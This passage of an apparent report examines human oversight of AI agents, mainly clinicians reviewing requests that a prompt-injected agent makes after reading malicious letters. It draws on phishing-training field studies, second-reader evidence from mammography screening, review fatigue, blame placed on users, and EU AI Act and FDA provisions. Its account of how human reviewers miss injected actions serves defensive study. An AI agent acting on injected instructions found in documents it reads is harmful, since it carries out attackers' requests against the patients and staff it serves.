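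In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees to see how one failure affects the next. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click again.

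One possible explanation is that a failure without consequences can embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotion or clearly explained how to report a suspicious message. It was stronger when the next message used similar persuasive cues. The employees weren't randomly assigned to see the training page, so these estimates depend on the statistical model. A hospital still has reason to compare feedback messages after a missed test rather than assume that any feedback helps.

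Li and colleagues are more hopeful about their simulated attacks through compromised agents, which they describe as a security flight simulator. Their evidence is that participants said they intended to be more cautious, but the study did not test them later. Phishing training also looked good in many early laboratory studies, but the large field trials found much smaller benefits or none.

Training may be harder to apply to agents than to email. Li and colleagues point out that people are naturally wary of an unsolicited message, but they have chosen to delegate work to an agent, so they mainly ask "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?"

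Reporting may be a better use of employees' vigilance. *Phishing in Organizations* found that a company could detect phishing effectively from its employees' reports without much extra work. If the same malicious letter reached 20 clinicians, each with an independent 13.6% chance of recognising and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. The hospital could then hold requests arising from similar letters. This wouldn't help against a letter written for one clinician, or undo approvals given before the report arrived.

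### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that, as in Yan's study, each reviewer catches 59.6% of harmful requests and refuses 5.9% of legitimate ones, and that either can block a request. If their decisions were independent, the pair would catch 84% of harmful requests and refuse 11% of legitimate ones. If both saw the same incomplete summary, they might miss the same attacks, and the second reviewer would add little.

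Breast cancer screening provides evidence of what a second reviewer adds, because two specialists often read the same mammograms. In a Dutch region, a second reader who couldn't see the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, and the number of women recalled for further tests from 30 to 36 per 1,000, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

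Seeing the first reviewer's decision can influence the second reviewer's. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, the second recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the decision was visible.

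This pattern suggests that a visible refusal might sway a second reviewer more than a visible approval. An approval adds little to what she already expected, since nearly all requests are legitimate. But the mammogram readers were specialists whose task was to examine cases, and each examined at least 5,000 a year. A busy clinician who sees a colleague's approval may feel that the checking is already done.

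Status could add to the pressure. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed Scottish screening data on 83,265 sets of mammograms and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. A junior doctor may similarly find it hard to refuse a request that a consultant has approved.

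The effect on patients is less clear. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in cancer detection whether the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader or visible, and de Vries and colleagues found no link between how often readers agreed and how many cancers they detected. In English and Scottish screening, a further reader or a group settles disagreements, which may limit any harm. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study without that step, in which screening detected 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

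Software can easily hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, so a hospital that uses two reviewers has little reason to show it. Giving them different evidence may help more. One clinician could compare the request with the original letter while a colleague, who hasn't read the letter, checks the address by telephone.

### Rotation and shift length

There is much less evidence on how long a reviewer should work before taking a break. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues changed position about every 20 minutes, but this was the airport's normal practice and the study didn't compare it with longer periods. The English mammography records came from a trial that tested reversing the order in which the second reader examined each batch, so that the two readers would be tired on different cases. This did not increase the number of cancers found.

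Neither result gives a time limit for approving an agent's actions. The falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers doesn't give one either, because Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes. An organisation that already plants test cases could find its own limit by randomly assigning reviewers to shorter or longer review periods and comparing their catch rates.

### Who is held responsible

The log may record which clinician approved an injected action, but not that she had 80 other requests that day or that the screen omitted the address. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that other people's choices made likely. They give the example of OpenAI, which told users when it announced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025 that "you're always in control" because the agent would ask before consequential actions.

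Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them share the responsibility. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure access to the records it would need after an incident and the right to an independent assessment. It should give reviewers time, training and relevant expertise, and decide who may stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or challenge its output. Because their fieldwork was in a biology laboratory, it supports these recommendations but does not show how often hospitals or companies blame users.

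If the hospital knows from its own tests that clinicians stop one harmful request in seven, it can't plausibly blame a missed attack on one person's lapse. That could discourage managers from running the tests, which is one reason for regulators or insurers to ask for them. Punishing individuals for their scores would be especially unfair when each has seen only a few tests.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before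 anyone acts on it.

None of these provisions sets a minimum catch rate. A hospital could teach its staff about automation bias and give them a working stop button without finding out whether they catch anything. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that only books appointments may not count as high-risk.

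The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 the law has excluded some software that gives clinicians recommendations about care from the definition of a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This could apply to an agent's advice about a drug, but it wouldn't govern whether the agent may email a record. The condition also concerns what the software allows clinicians to review, so linking the advice to the original letter could help a developer meet it even if the clinician never opens the link.
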